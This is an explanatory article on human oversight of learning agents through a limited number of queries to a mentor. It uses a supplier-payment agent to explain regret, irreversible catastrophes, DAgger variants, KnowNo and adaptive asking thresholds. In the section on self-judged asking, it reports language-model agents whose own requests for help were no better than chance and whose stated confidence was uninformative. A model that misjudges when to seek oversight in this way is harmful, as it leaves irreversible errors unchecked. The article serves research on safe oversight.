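# Supervising learning agents with a limited number of questions to a human mentor

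## How a mentor supervises an agent by answering its questions

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour with experience. One way to supervise such an agent is to let it ask a human mentor what to do in its current situation, and to have it ask less often as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the examples of a doctor who oversees AI doctors and a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle in an emergency. The theory belongs to online learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent's mistakes count from the start of learning.

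A software agent that pays a company's suppliers can illustrate the definitions. About 40 invoices arrive each working day, and the agent can pay, hold or reject each one. The company's accountant is its mentor. Nobody can recall money sent to the wrong account.

That last condition is realistic. FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's service for instant transfers between banks, settles payments in real time at all hours, every day, according to the Fed's rule in the Federal Register (2022). The Fed has conceded that the "irrevocable, real-time nature" of such payments makes fraud harder to detect and prevent, as PYMNTS reported in *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*. Software agents have already made payments of this kind by mistake. In February 2026 a crypto trading bot named Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent its whole holding of one token to a stranger on X, though reports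 disagree on the sum and the cause. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that a software bug made the bot send 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth roughly $250,000. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000 and attributes the transfer to a misread request for a small donation.

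### One step of the loop

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. For the payment agent, each time step runs as follows.

1. An invoice arrives, and the agent observes the situation: the supplier, the amount, the account number, past dealings.
2. The agent's asking rule decides whether to make a query, which is one request for the mentor's help in this situation.
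3. If the agent makes a query, the accountant shows the action she would take, and the agent sees it before acting. If it makes no query, it learns nothing about what she would have done.
4. The agent acts. The situation, the action and any answer join its history, and both the asking rule and the choice of action can draw on that history at the next step.

Suppose invoice 212 comes from a supplier the agent has paid a dozen times, but with a new account number. The agent asks the accountant, who answers "hold", and the agent holds. When another long-standing supplier changes its account a month later, the agent may use that answer and hold without asking. This relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a possible loss that grows with the difference between the two. Without some such assumption,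 each answer would be useful only for the case the agent asked about.

The mentor answers a query with an action, without giving a reason or a grade. In the 2024 model, the agent never sees a score, so it receives instruction only through queries. Plaut and colleagues chose this because the score in that model is the chance of avoiding disaster at a given step, which nobody can observe. For example, an agent that pays a doubtful account without causing a disaster can't tell how likely a disaster was.

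*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar act-or-ask loop for present-day AI agents. The agent first produces an output alone, then computes a score from the input and that output, and uses the score to decide whether to proceed or seek support. The paper measures the share of cases where the agent proceeded without support, out of all those where support would have helped. If support would have helped in 50 cases and the user tolerates a share of 10 per cent, the agent may proceed without it in five of them. The theory of mentors instead compares the agent's performance with the mentor's.

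### Regret, and how it grows

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A crude example is "Pay if the account number is on file and the amount is under $5,000; otherwise hold." The accountant also has a policy, whether or not she could write it down.

The time horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the agent is judged. At 40 invoices a day, a year of 250 working days gives T = 10,000.

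Regret is how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done over the time horizon. If each invoice handled correctly earns one point, and the accountant would have scored 9,990 while the agent scores 9,900, the regret is 90, or 0.009 per invoice. Most of learning theory measures regret against the best possible policy, but here the standard is the mentor, and the theory allows her to be imperfect. An agent with zero regret therefore only matches the accountant's score, which reflects her ten mistakes.

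The theorems are about how a total changes as T grows. A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per step goes to zero, and subconstant if it goes to zero itself. The functions in this table are only illustrations.

| T | A sublinear total (√T) | The same, per step | A subconstant total (10/√T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
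| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Sublinear regret is a sensible target when a mistake results in a late fee, but a bad one when mistakes are irreversible, meaning that later good behaviour cannot make up for them. The theory papers call such mistakes catastrophes. Under the second column, an agent handling a million invoices could make 1,000 payments to fraudsters and still count as a success.

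Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret in their 2024 paper, and they change the agent's score to the probability of getting through the whole time horizon without a catastrophe. This is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Say the accountant never makes an irreversible error, and the agent makes one with probability 1 in 10,000 per invoice. Over a year of 10,000 invoices, the agent's chance of making no irreversible error is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.37, so its regret is about 0.63. If the probability of an error is one in a million per invoice, the agent's chance of making none is about 0.99 and its regret is about 0.01.

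"As T grows" compares deployments of different lengths, each with a T that the agent knows from the start. If the query rate goes to zero, the agent needs to ask about a smaller share of the invoices in a run of a million than in a run of 10,000. It may still send the accountant questions at any point in either run.

### Two aims that pull against each other

The agent must perform nearly as well as the mentor while needing the mentor less and less. Plaut and colleagues state these as separate requirements, sublinear regret and a sublinear number of queries, and call the second "becoming self-sufficient." The mentor stays available at every step, even as queries become rarer.

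Either aim is trivial to meet on its own. An agent that asks the accountant about all 10,000 invoices copies her exactly and has no regret, but she has done the whole job herself. An agent that never asks takes none of her time, but it can find out that an unfamiliar account belongs to a thief only by paying it. Each invoice the agent doesn't ask about saves her a little attention and leaves one more decision to the agent's judgement. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both aims together under stated assumptions.

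### Why trial and error fails

An agent without a mentor usually learns by trying things. The payment agent would send money to a few doubtful accounts and see which suppliers complained. Standard algorithms for learning this way have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees assume that the agent can recover from every error, either because something resets it to its starting point at intervals or because it can get from any state of the world to any other. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that optimism about untried actions depends on this assumption, since later gains have to be able to offset early losses.

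Without the assumption, an agent can face the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It has two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, but the agent can't tell which is which. Trying either action could trap it in low reward, while avoiding both would mean missing the high reward.

Marcus Hutter gave a numerical version much earlier, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. There are two possible worlds. The right first output is 0 in world 0 and 1 in world 1. A right first output earns the agent one point at every step, and a wrong one earns it nothing at any step. An agent that knows its world collects T points over T steps. An agent that doesn't know must still choose, and either output earns zero in one of the worlds. Tossing a coin helps only a little. The agent then expects T/2 points in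 either world, so its regret, meaning its shortfall against an agent that knows, is also T/2, or 5,000 when T is 10,000. This regret is linear in T, and a better learning algorithm cannot reduce it, because the agent gets evidence about its world only after making the only choice that affects its reward.

Suppose the payment agent's company owes a supplier a sum equal to its whole cash balance, and two letters give different account numbers. A mentor who knows the supplier can say which is correct, so the agent needs only one query and incurs no regret. The dangerous step is obvious in this example, but in an ordinary stream of invoices the agent also has to work out which step is dangerous.

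Some theories use a weaker standard of success, comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so an agent that chose wrongly and ended up there does "as well as possible" from then on. Plaut and colleagues reject this standard for high-stakes use. In their definition of regret, the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each follows its own path, so an agent in Hell is compared with a mentor who would have reached Heaven. Pursuing even the weaker standard is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent that is certain to do as well as possible eventually must explore so thoroughly that, where traps exist, it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

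An agent can sometimes avoid fatal mistakes without a mentor. Its designers may know in advance which actions are fatal, or it may have a safe action to fall back on. Liaw and Plaut study the second case, in which the agent can always abstain for a reward of zero and acts only in situations close enough to those it already handles well. But abstaining teaches the agent nothing about what acting would have brought, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation lies far from the familiar ones. A payment agent that holds every invoice from an unknown supplier avoids paying thieves but never learns which new suppliers are honest. The accountant can tell it without the agent having to risk a payment. However, employing her costs money, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor. Sharing one mentor among many agents brings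 its own difficulties.

### Two senses of "scalable oversight"

The shortage of human time connects this work to scalable oversight, in the older of the two senses researchers give that term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how pleased the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers must make the best use of limited oversight. One of the paper's proposals is for the agent to make few requests for feedback and choose the steps where it would learn most.

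That feedback evaluated what the agent had already done, whereas a mentor answers before the agent acts. Amodei and colleagues consider a closer precedent in the same paper's discussion of exploration, where the agent checks risky actions with a human. They recognized that there might be too many of these actions, or that they might happen too fast, for a person to judge. The agent would have to be good at telling which actions were actually risky, and it would need something safe to do while it waited. A decade later, this is still a fair description of the problem.

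The newer sense concerns the difficulty of supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform humans at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the term this way while crediting the 2016 paper, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses it for both problems.

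The accountant can judge any invoice in a quarter of an hour by ringing the supplier and finding the contract, but she does not have that much time for every invoice. If the agent instead proposed a refinancing of the company's debts that she could not evaluate in a month, she would have the other problem, which limiting queries would not solve. Regret could not measure that problem either, since it compares the agent's choices with the mentor's, and an agent that follows her mistaken approval has no regret.

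The line between having too many actions to review and having actions too difficult to judge depends partly on budget. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, grants that some actions may be too subtle to judge at any affordable price. He thinks the more central case is that people could understand any single action given enough time, but agents take too many actions for anyone to spend that time on each. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, similarly expect the volume of output in AI laboratories to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Their evidence about volume is a fall in human review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects, but their claim that difficulty will become a problem later is a forecast.

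Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short. The budget may allow too few answers, or the answers may come too late. As an example of the first, suppose the accountant can give the agent an hour a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can then answer four queries a day, or one for every ten invoices. If the company grows to 400 invoices a day and she still has only an hour, the agent can ask about one in a hundred. Limiting the agent to a sublinear number of queries formalizes this constraint.

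The theory fits late answers less well. In the loop of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers within the same step, before the agent acts, so the theorems cover the number of queries but not the time spent waiting. If an invoice is due at five and the accountant is in a meeting until six, the payment agent can hold the payment and the company pays a late fee. A vehicle at speed may have no action as harmless as that while it waits.

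## Choosing what the mentor answers and when the agent asks

In the loop that Plaut and colleagues study, the accountant helps by showing the action she would take. She could also veto a payment the agent proposes, score it afterwards, process a run of invoices herself, or write the agent advice. These forms of help differ in what the agent learns from them and how much work they take, and a score comes too late to prevent a bad payment.

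| Form of help | What the agent learns | What it costs the mentor | Can it prevent an irreversible error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing an action | What to do in this situation | One decision | Yes, if the agent waits for the answer |
| Vetoing an action | That one action is wrong here | A quick yes or no, on every proposal she screens | Yes |
| Scoring an action already taken | How good that action was | One judgement, at a time that suits her | No |
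| Taking over for a stretch | A run of actions, including how to recover | Full attention, plus the time to switch tasks | Yes, if she steps in early enough |
| Advising in words | A rule or plan that may cover many situations | Reading the problem and writing an answer | Yes, if the agent asks before it fails |

A veto is quick to give but carries little information. If the accountant blocks "pay", the agent still has to choose between "hold" and "reject". An agent choosing among thousands of possible refund amounts would learn almost nothing from one refusal. If she doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether she approved the payment or didn't look at it.

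An agent that learns from scores learns by trial and error, because it has to act before the mentor can score it. If the accountant gives zero to a payment that went to a thief, the agent can avoid the next such payment, but the money from the first is gone. When mistakes can be reversed, scores use the accountant's time well, because she can mark a week's work on Friday afternoon instead of stopping for each question.

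### Shown actions and takeovers

The accountant could show her actions in advance by letting the agent study a year of invoices she has already processed. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and its known weakness is that the agent sees only the situations that a competent person gets into. After its first mistake, the agent may face a situation she never did, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an agent that errs with probability ε per step in the mentor's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

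Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the mentor's answers in situations that the agent itself reaches. In the first round, the mentor acts and the agent trains on the record. In each later round, the agent does some or all of the acting, the mentor labels each situation with the action she would have taken, and the agent retrains on all the labels so far. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers. An agent that trained only on a human's laps kept falling off however many laps it studied, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

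DAgger's guarantee depends on a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the mentor acts from then on. The agent's extra cost is at most about uTε. If the mentor can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and errors don't compound. The kart game made recovery easy by putting a fallen kart back on the track. If one mistake can ruin every later step, u is as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. A payment to a thief is harder to recover from, because the bank won't reverse it.

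Each lap also produced about 1,000 situations to label, so 15 rounds took about 15,000 answers. DAgger has no rule for when to ask, so the mentor labels everything. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a person who labels by turning the wheel while the agent is still steering feels the car lag behind, which probably makes the labels worse and can make the drive less safe. In their variant, the human takes full control when she judges it necessary, and the agent learns from what she does until she hands control back. They report better performance than DAgger in both simulated and real driving.

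Each takeover adds a fixed amount of time, since the person has to stop what she is doing, work out what is going on, and later find her place again. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the burden as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the length of each takeover. Suppose switching takes the accountant as long as processing five invoices. Three takeovers of ten invoices each then take her as long as 45 invoices, while ten takeovers of three invoices each take as long as 80, though she processes 30 invoices either way.

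### Advice in words

A mentor can settle a whole class of cases with a sentence such as "never pay a changed account until you have phoned the supplier", instead of showing the right action in each one. The agent then has to turn the sentence into actions, which is difficult. Wang, He and Lu studied this in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) using AHCE, a system in which a language-model agent playing Minecraft can consult a human player.

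AHCE's planner splits a goal such as "craft a stone pickaxe" into sub-tasks. If a sub-task runs past a step limit, it fails, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. After more than three failures in a row, the agent asks for help. A separate language model questions the human and turns the replies into a plan, which either goes into the planner's instructions or triggers a preset manoeuvre, such as walking forward for ten seconds to get out of a desert. Wang and colleagues trained the questioning model on general multi-step quiz questions and excluded Minecraft, so that it would learn to consult a source without memorizing facts about the game.

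Ten experienced players each acted as the expert for one run through 15 tasks. The agent completed every easy task without help. On hard tasks, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time alone and 82 per cent with the expert and the larger of two questioning models. Much of that gain came from having a human expert, since the agent succeeded on 68 per cent of hard tasks when the expert read its log and wrote advice with no model asking questions. The questioning model also cut the expert's time per hard task from 310 seconds to 79.

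Asking only after repeated failures would be unacceptable for an agent that handles payments. It suits tasks where failures do little harm, which is mostly the case in Minecraft. Even there, when the researchers let the agent fail more than three times before asking, its success at crafting a stone pickaxe dropped sharply, apparently because it got into states it couldn't escape. Asking sooner took more of the expert's time. With a limit of one failure, the expert was busy for nearly 30 per cent of the task time, compared with 10 per cent with a limit of three.

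AHCE also isn't designed to need the expert less over time. The advice gives the planner missing knowledge only temporarily, and the researchers had removed the memory that stored solutions from earlier runs, so the agent would presumably ask about the same pickaxe again in the next world.

### What a query is worth

An ideal asking rule would have the agent ask whenever asking costs less, on average, than acting alone. Suppose a query costs $2 of the accountant's time and a wrong payment costs $500. If the agent's chance of error on an invoice is p, acting alone costs an average of $500p, so asking is cheaper when p is above 2/500, or 0.4 per cent.

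That calculation is correct only if the accountant never makes mistakes. If she makes ten in 10,000 invoices, a query removes only the part of the risk above 0.1 per cent, and the threshold rises to 0.5 per cent. The threshold falls when the agent can reuse an answer. If one answer settles this invoice and nine more like it, the $2 protects ten payments, and the threshold for asking an infallible accountant is 0.04 per cent. An agent should therefore ask more readily early on, when each answer can apply to more future cases.

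The weak point is that the agent has to estimate p. Suppose the true chance of error for a class of invoices is 2 per cent, but the agent believes it is 0.1 per cent. The agent expects acting alone to cost 50 cents per payment, which is less than the $2 price of a query, so it never asks. It actually loses $10 per payment on average. The opposite mistake is less costly, because an agent that believes the chance is 2 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent spends $2 on a query to avoid an average loss of 50 cents.

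The overconfident agent is also unlikely to discover its mistake, since it never asks about these invoices. The calculation also assumes that the company can absorb the loss and average it over many payments. If a single error would bankrupt the company at a cost of $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.00004 per cent, and no agent could tell from experience whether an invoice's risk was above or below it.

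### Asking at random, and asking when in doubt

The simplest asking rule ignores p and asks at random, at a fixed rate. At a rate of 10 per cent, the payment agent sends the accountant about four invoices a day. If one invoice in 200 carries a thief's account number, the rule catches about a tenth of those and lets the rest through. The number of queries also grows in proportion to T, so the agent never becomes self-sufficient. However, the rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence in itself, and more sophisticated methods include a little randomness for that reason.

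The random rate can fall over time. In DAgger, the mentor may choose the actions with a probability that shrinks each round, for example 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, but she still labels every state visited. Ross and colleagues tried this on a Super Mario game with stages about 4,200 units long. Mario travelled 3,030 units on average when the probability halved each round, and 2,980 when the agent took over completely after the first round. They suggest that the mentor's occasional moves freed Mario from obstacles where the agent got stuck, which made the data more varied.

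An easier option with a language-model agent is to let it decide for itself whether it needs help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* measured how well this works for three models on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and competition mathematics. Help came as extra clinical findings, database queries, details of the house, or hints from a stronger model. The table gives the results for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The last column is 100 per cent minus the asking rate, because an agent that asks at random in 47 per cent of cases misses 53 per cent of those where help would have mattered.

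| Task | Help would have mattered | Agent asked | Share of those cases it missed | Share missed by asking at random equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Data tables | 19% | 46% | 43% | 54% |
| Household plans | 51% | 63% | 34% | 37% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |

On diagnosis, the agent's own judgement of when to ask for help was no better than chance. On mathematics it was better than chance, but the agent asked in 65 per cent of cases when help mattered in only 4 per cent. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did no better than chance on household plans or mathematics. None of these models was strong by the standards of mid-2026, so the figures are poor evidence about the best current agents. They do show that a request for help can look thoughtful but carry no information about whether help is needed.

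Asking the agent for a numerical estimate doesn't reliably fix this. The researchers also had each agent state how likely help was to lead it to a correct answer it didn't already have. On data tables and mathematics, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave about the same estimates whether or not help would have mattered.

### Disagreement, risk and distance

Designers can train several copies of the agent on different samples of the mentor's answers and check whether the copies agree, instead of relying on what the agent reports. Suppose five copies estimate the chance that the accountant would pay an invoice. For a familiar supplier they give 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, and the agent goes ahead. For an odd one they give 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.95. The average is 0.63, but the standard deviation is 0.29, so the agent asks.

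*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) used this kind of spread to decide when a novice may act. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the novice acts only if the spread is below one threshold and the difference between its action and the expert's is below another. Measuring this difference requires the expert to supply an action at every step, so the rule protects the system during training but does not reduce the expert's work.

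Copies that learned from the same experience can also agree and be wrong. If no invoice in the accountant's records had a forged letterhead, all five copies may be confident about the first one that does. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, warn that estimates based on disagreement can be overconfident when conditions change after training.

Other single-robot successors to DAgger used different signals to decide when to ask. SafeDAgger asks when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the human's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for handing control back to the robot, so it calls the human less often and the human stays in control longer. Hoque and colleagues object that a difference in action may not matter when a robot arm is moving through free air, while a tiny one ruins a grasp. Small errors can also cause failure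 in situations that are entirely familiar to the robot.

ThriftyDAgger asks for help on either of two grounds: copies of the robot's policy disagree, which it treats as a sign of novelty, or a separate estimate gives the robot a low chance of finishing the task. The user states a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the system sets each threshold so that only the top 1 per cent of past situations would have exceeded it. Because either ground is enough, total requests can approach twice the budget. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and a low estimated chance of success did so at 0.79 per cent.

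After training on that task with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's two reasons for asking reduced its successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger required more human actions per episode, about 44 compared with 13 for LazyDAgger, but interrupted the human less often. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that the method depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

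Under a distance rule, the agent asks the mentor whenever the current situation is further than a fixed distance from every situation it has already asked about. Otherwise, it copies the mentor's answer from the nearest one. The rule needs no estimate of confidence and is the natural choice under local generalization. Plaut and colleagues base their guarantees on it. As the agent asks about more situations, fewer new ones are far from all of them, so it asks less often.

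Whether the agent asks the mentor then depends on how the designer measures distance. An invoice from a familiar supplier with a new account number may match last month's in 29 fields out of 30. If each field counts equally, the invoice is close to a dozen safe payments, so the agent pays it without asking. The designer has to know beforehand that the account number matters more than the delivery address.

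### Thresholds set from past errors

Each of these signals needs a cut-off, and a number such as 0.29 doesn't by itself indicate how often the agent will be wrong. One way to set the cut-off is to use cases where the right action is known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this with KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo handles this case as follows.

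1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a probability to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability clears a bar.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it shows them to a human, who chooses.

The bar comes from about 400 earlier examples with known correct answers. In the basic version, if the user tolerates failure in 15 per cent of cases, the bar is set at the probability that the correct option reached in 341 of the 400. If that bar is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both clear it, so the robot asks. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the correct option clears the bar at least 85 per cent of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly off. Bad probabilities do lead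 to more questions. GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of content, still met the target but asked in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for the main model.

On a real kitchen robot given deliberately ambiguous instructions, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent with no help. Another method, which added options until their combined probability passed a set level, needed help in 81 per cent of cases to do equally well. In simulation, Ren and colleagues also tried simply having the model label itself "certain" or "uncertain". This did well at some success levels, but the user could not choose the level.

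The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the earlier ones and that the human always helps correctly. It also requires many labeled examples when failures must be rare. With N examples, the method can't guarantee a failure rate below 1 in N + 1. If the limit is stricter, the method keeps every option and the agent asks every time. To guarantee at most one failure in 10,000, the accountant would have to label 9,999 invoices first, which is nearly a year of the agent's work. The guarantee covers the average over all cases, so the failures it allows may include the most expensive ones.

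Because conditions also change, Zhao and colleagues built ConformalDAgger to adjust during use. The robot puts an interval around its intended action and asks the human for help when the interval gets too wide. Each time the human shows an action, the interval widens if the action fell outside it and shrinks if the action fell inside. If the target is for one action in ten to fall outside, an action outside widens the interval nine times as much as an action inside shrinks it. If the robot sees the human's actions only a tenth of the time, each action it sees changes the interval ten times as much.

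In one test, a person who had taught a robot arm to wipe in straight lines switched to a zigzag. The robot became less certain and asked more often than it did with EnsembleDAgger, so it learned the new style faster. However, the method's guarantee applies to the long-run average, and the paper acknowledges that real deployments end.

### A threshold that moves as the agent works

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* applies the same idea to agents that act or ask. It bases the decision to ask on the chance that help would improve the result, rather than on the agent's uncertainty. An agent may be very unsure about an invoice, but asking the accountant gains nothing if she can't make sense of it either. If the aim is to make as few requests as possible while missing at most a set share of the cases where help matters, the best rule is to ask whenever that chance is above a fixed threshold.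 In practice, neither the chance nor the right threshold is known, so the agent uses a score in place of the chance and adjusts the threshold as it goes.

The agent always asks when the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise asks with a small probability, say 10 per cent. Without these random requests, it could never discover that it was missing useful help, because it learns whether help would have mattered only by getting it.

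The threshold changes only after a request where help mattered. If the score was above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly and the agent asks a little less often. If only the random draw led to the request, the agent has found a case it would normally have missed, and the threshold drops sharply. With a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the rise is 0.001 and the drop is 0.08. The drop is large partly because each case found this way represents about ten that came up below the threshold.

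The method's guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it is weak until the agent has met many cases where help would have mattered. With those settings, the method guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate will be below about 16 per cent after 100,000 such cases. If help matters for 2 per cent of invoices, the payment agent meets 200 such cases a year and would take 500 years to reach that number. After 1,000 cases, the guarantee rules out very little. In the experiments, the miss rate approached its target much sooner than the guarantee ensures, in all twelve pairings of a model and a task.

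To compare request rates fairly, the researchers set the tolerated miss rate in each pairing to the rate the agent had achieved when deciding for itself. A score learned from the task's text needed fewer requests than the agent's own decisions in all twelve pairings. A score that applied learned corrections to the agent's stated confidence needed fewer in eleven. Stated confidence alone was sometimes better than the agent's own decisions and sometimes much worse.

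This is good evidence that an outside rule can allocate requests better than these agents do. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the miss rates in the comparison ranged from 11 to 71 per cent. The random requests also keep the query rate from ever falling to zero. At 10 per cent, the accountant gets at least four questions a day on average for as long as the agent runs. The method also doesn't count the times when help does harm. With Qwen-2.5-7B on diagnosis, extra findings corrected about 11 per cent of the answers and must have made about as many wrong, because overall accuracy barely changed.

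### Who decides when to interrupt

Under all these rules the agent decides when to ask, but in HG-DAgger the human decides when to step in. In principle, this gets around the problem of an agent that estimates a probability of 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent. The accountant can stop a payment even if the agent would not have asked about it. But she has to be watching at the right moment, and if she watches every invoice, the agent saves her little work.

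Hoque and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring-and-peg task. When ThriftyDAgger decided when the robots asked for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. When participants had to decide when to intervene, they watched all three robots instead of playing. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with 7.9 interventions under ThriftyDAgger, and 5.1 with 10.6 interventions when people decided. Participants also found deciding for themselves more frustrating. The researchers suspect that watching three robots at once was too hard.

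However, a badly designed trigger did worse than a human watcher. With SafeDAgger, people were interrupted 22 times and the robots completed only 3 tasks. In the ring-and-peg task, which used a single robot, the robot trained by a human who could step in at any time succeeded in all 20 attempts, the same as with ThriftyDAgger. With LazyDAgger, it succeeded in only 11.

The two arrangements can be combined. ConformalDAgger lets the human step in without being asked and treats her action as further evidence of how wrong the robot is, so a single intervention can make the robot ask more often afterwards. How much this adds depends on whether the human can see the errors. A ring jammed against a peg is obvious on a screen, but a payment to a thief looks like every other line on the list, and the accountant would catch it only by checking the account number herself.

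## What a limited number of queries can guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee covers an average over many cases, so the failures it allows could include a payment that bankrupts the company. Plaut and colleagues instead prove results about the chance of finishing a whole run without a catastrophe. The final version of their first paper, published in 2025, measures regret differently from earlier drafts.

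### A score the agent never sees

Plaut and colleagues call the agent's situation at each step its input. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and the agent's score for the run is the product of its payoffs. If holding an invoice has no risk of catastrophe and paying it has a 1 per cent risk, the payoffs are 1 and 0.99. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

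Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, when both face the same inputs. The payment agent had a 0.37 chance of surviving a year. Compared with an accountant who never errs, the plain difference in their chances was 0.63, and the regret is about 1.

The plain difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe is close to the difference of their logarithms when the risks are small, but the two measures diverge when the mentor herself is likely to fail over a long run. Suppose she survives each step with probability 0.999 and the agent with probability 0.998. After 10,000 steps, her chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 0.000045 and the agent's is about 0.000000002. The plain difference is tiny, so the agent seems to have matched her, although it ran twice her risk at every step. The difference of logarithms is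 about 10, which reflects that extra risk.

A single payoff of zero makes the agent's regret infinite. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's own payoff stays above some positive minimum, which the definition requires. They also prove each main result for additive regret, which sums the extra risk the agent takes at each step compared with the mentor. An agent that takes an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 on each of 50 invoices has an additive regret of 0.005. Most of the calculations below use additive regret, which is easier to work with.

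### What an answer is worth in a similar case

Local generalization has an exact form in this model. Write π(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) for the payoff of action y in that situation. Then for any two situations x and x′, and at every step,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The first payoff is what the agent gets in x by taking the mentor's action for x, and the second is what it gets in x by taking her action for x′ instead. The constant L limits how fast the payoff can fall as x′ gets further from x. If L is 1 and two invoices are 0.01 apart, using the answer for one on the other reduces safety by at most one percentage point.

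Suppose the accountant's action for invoice A is perfectly safe there but would certainly be catastrophic for invoice B, where she would do something else. The left side of the formula is then 1, so the two invoices must be at least 1/L apart. Local generalization therefore means assuming that two situations are always far apart if the mentor's safe action in one would be catastrophic in the other. An agent that reuses the mentor's answers only over distances shorter than 1/L can't copy an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

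Whether this assumption is plausible depends on how the inputs are encoded as numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, which is probably about as dangerous as a 3.1 mm spot in the same place. If the danger jumped between those two sizes, an encoding that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better one would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding. It only needs to know how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

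They also prove that the agent needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose invoice amounts fall into 1,000 equal bands, the accountant holds every invoice in one band and pays all the others, and every departure from her choice is fatal, however similar the invoices are. An agent that has queried in 100 bands has about a 90 per cent chance of having missed the band she holds. Over 10,000 invoices, about ten will fall in that band. The agent can pay them, which is fatal, or it can hold invoices in the bands it hasn't checked, which is almost certain to be fatal too. The agent therefore fails about nine times in ten, even though her policy is very simple.

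### Why sublinear queries fail in general

Local generalization alone isn't enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has unbounded regret in the worst case. To prove this, they construct an environment in which every such algorithm fails.

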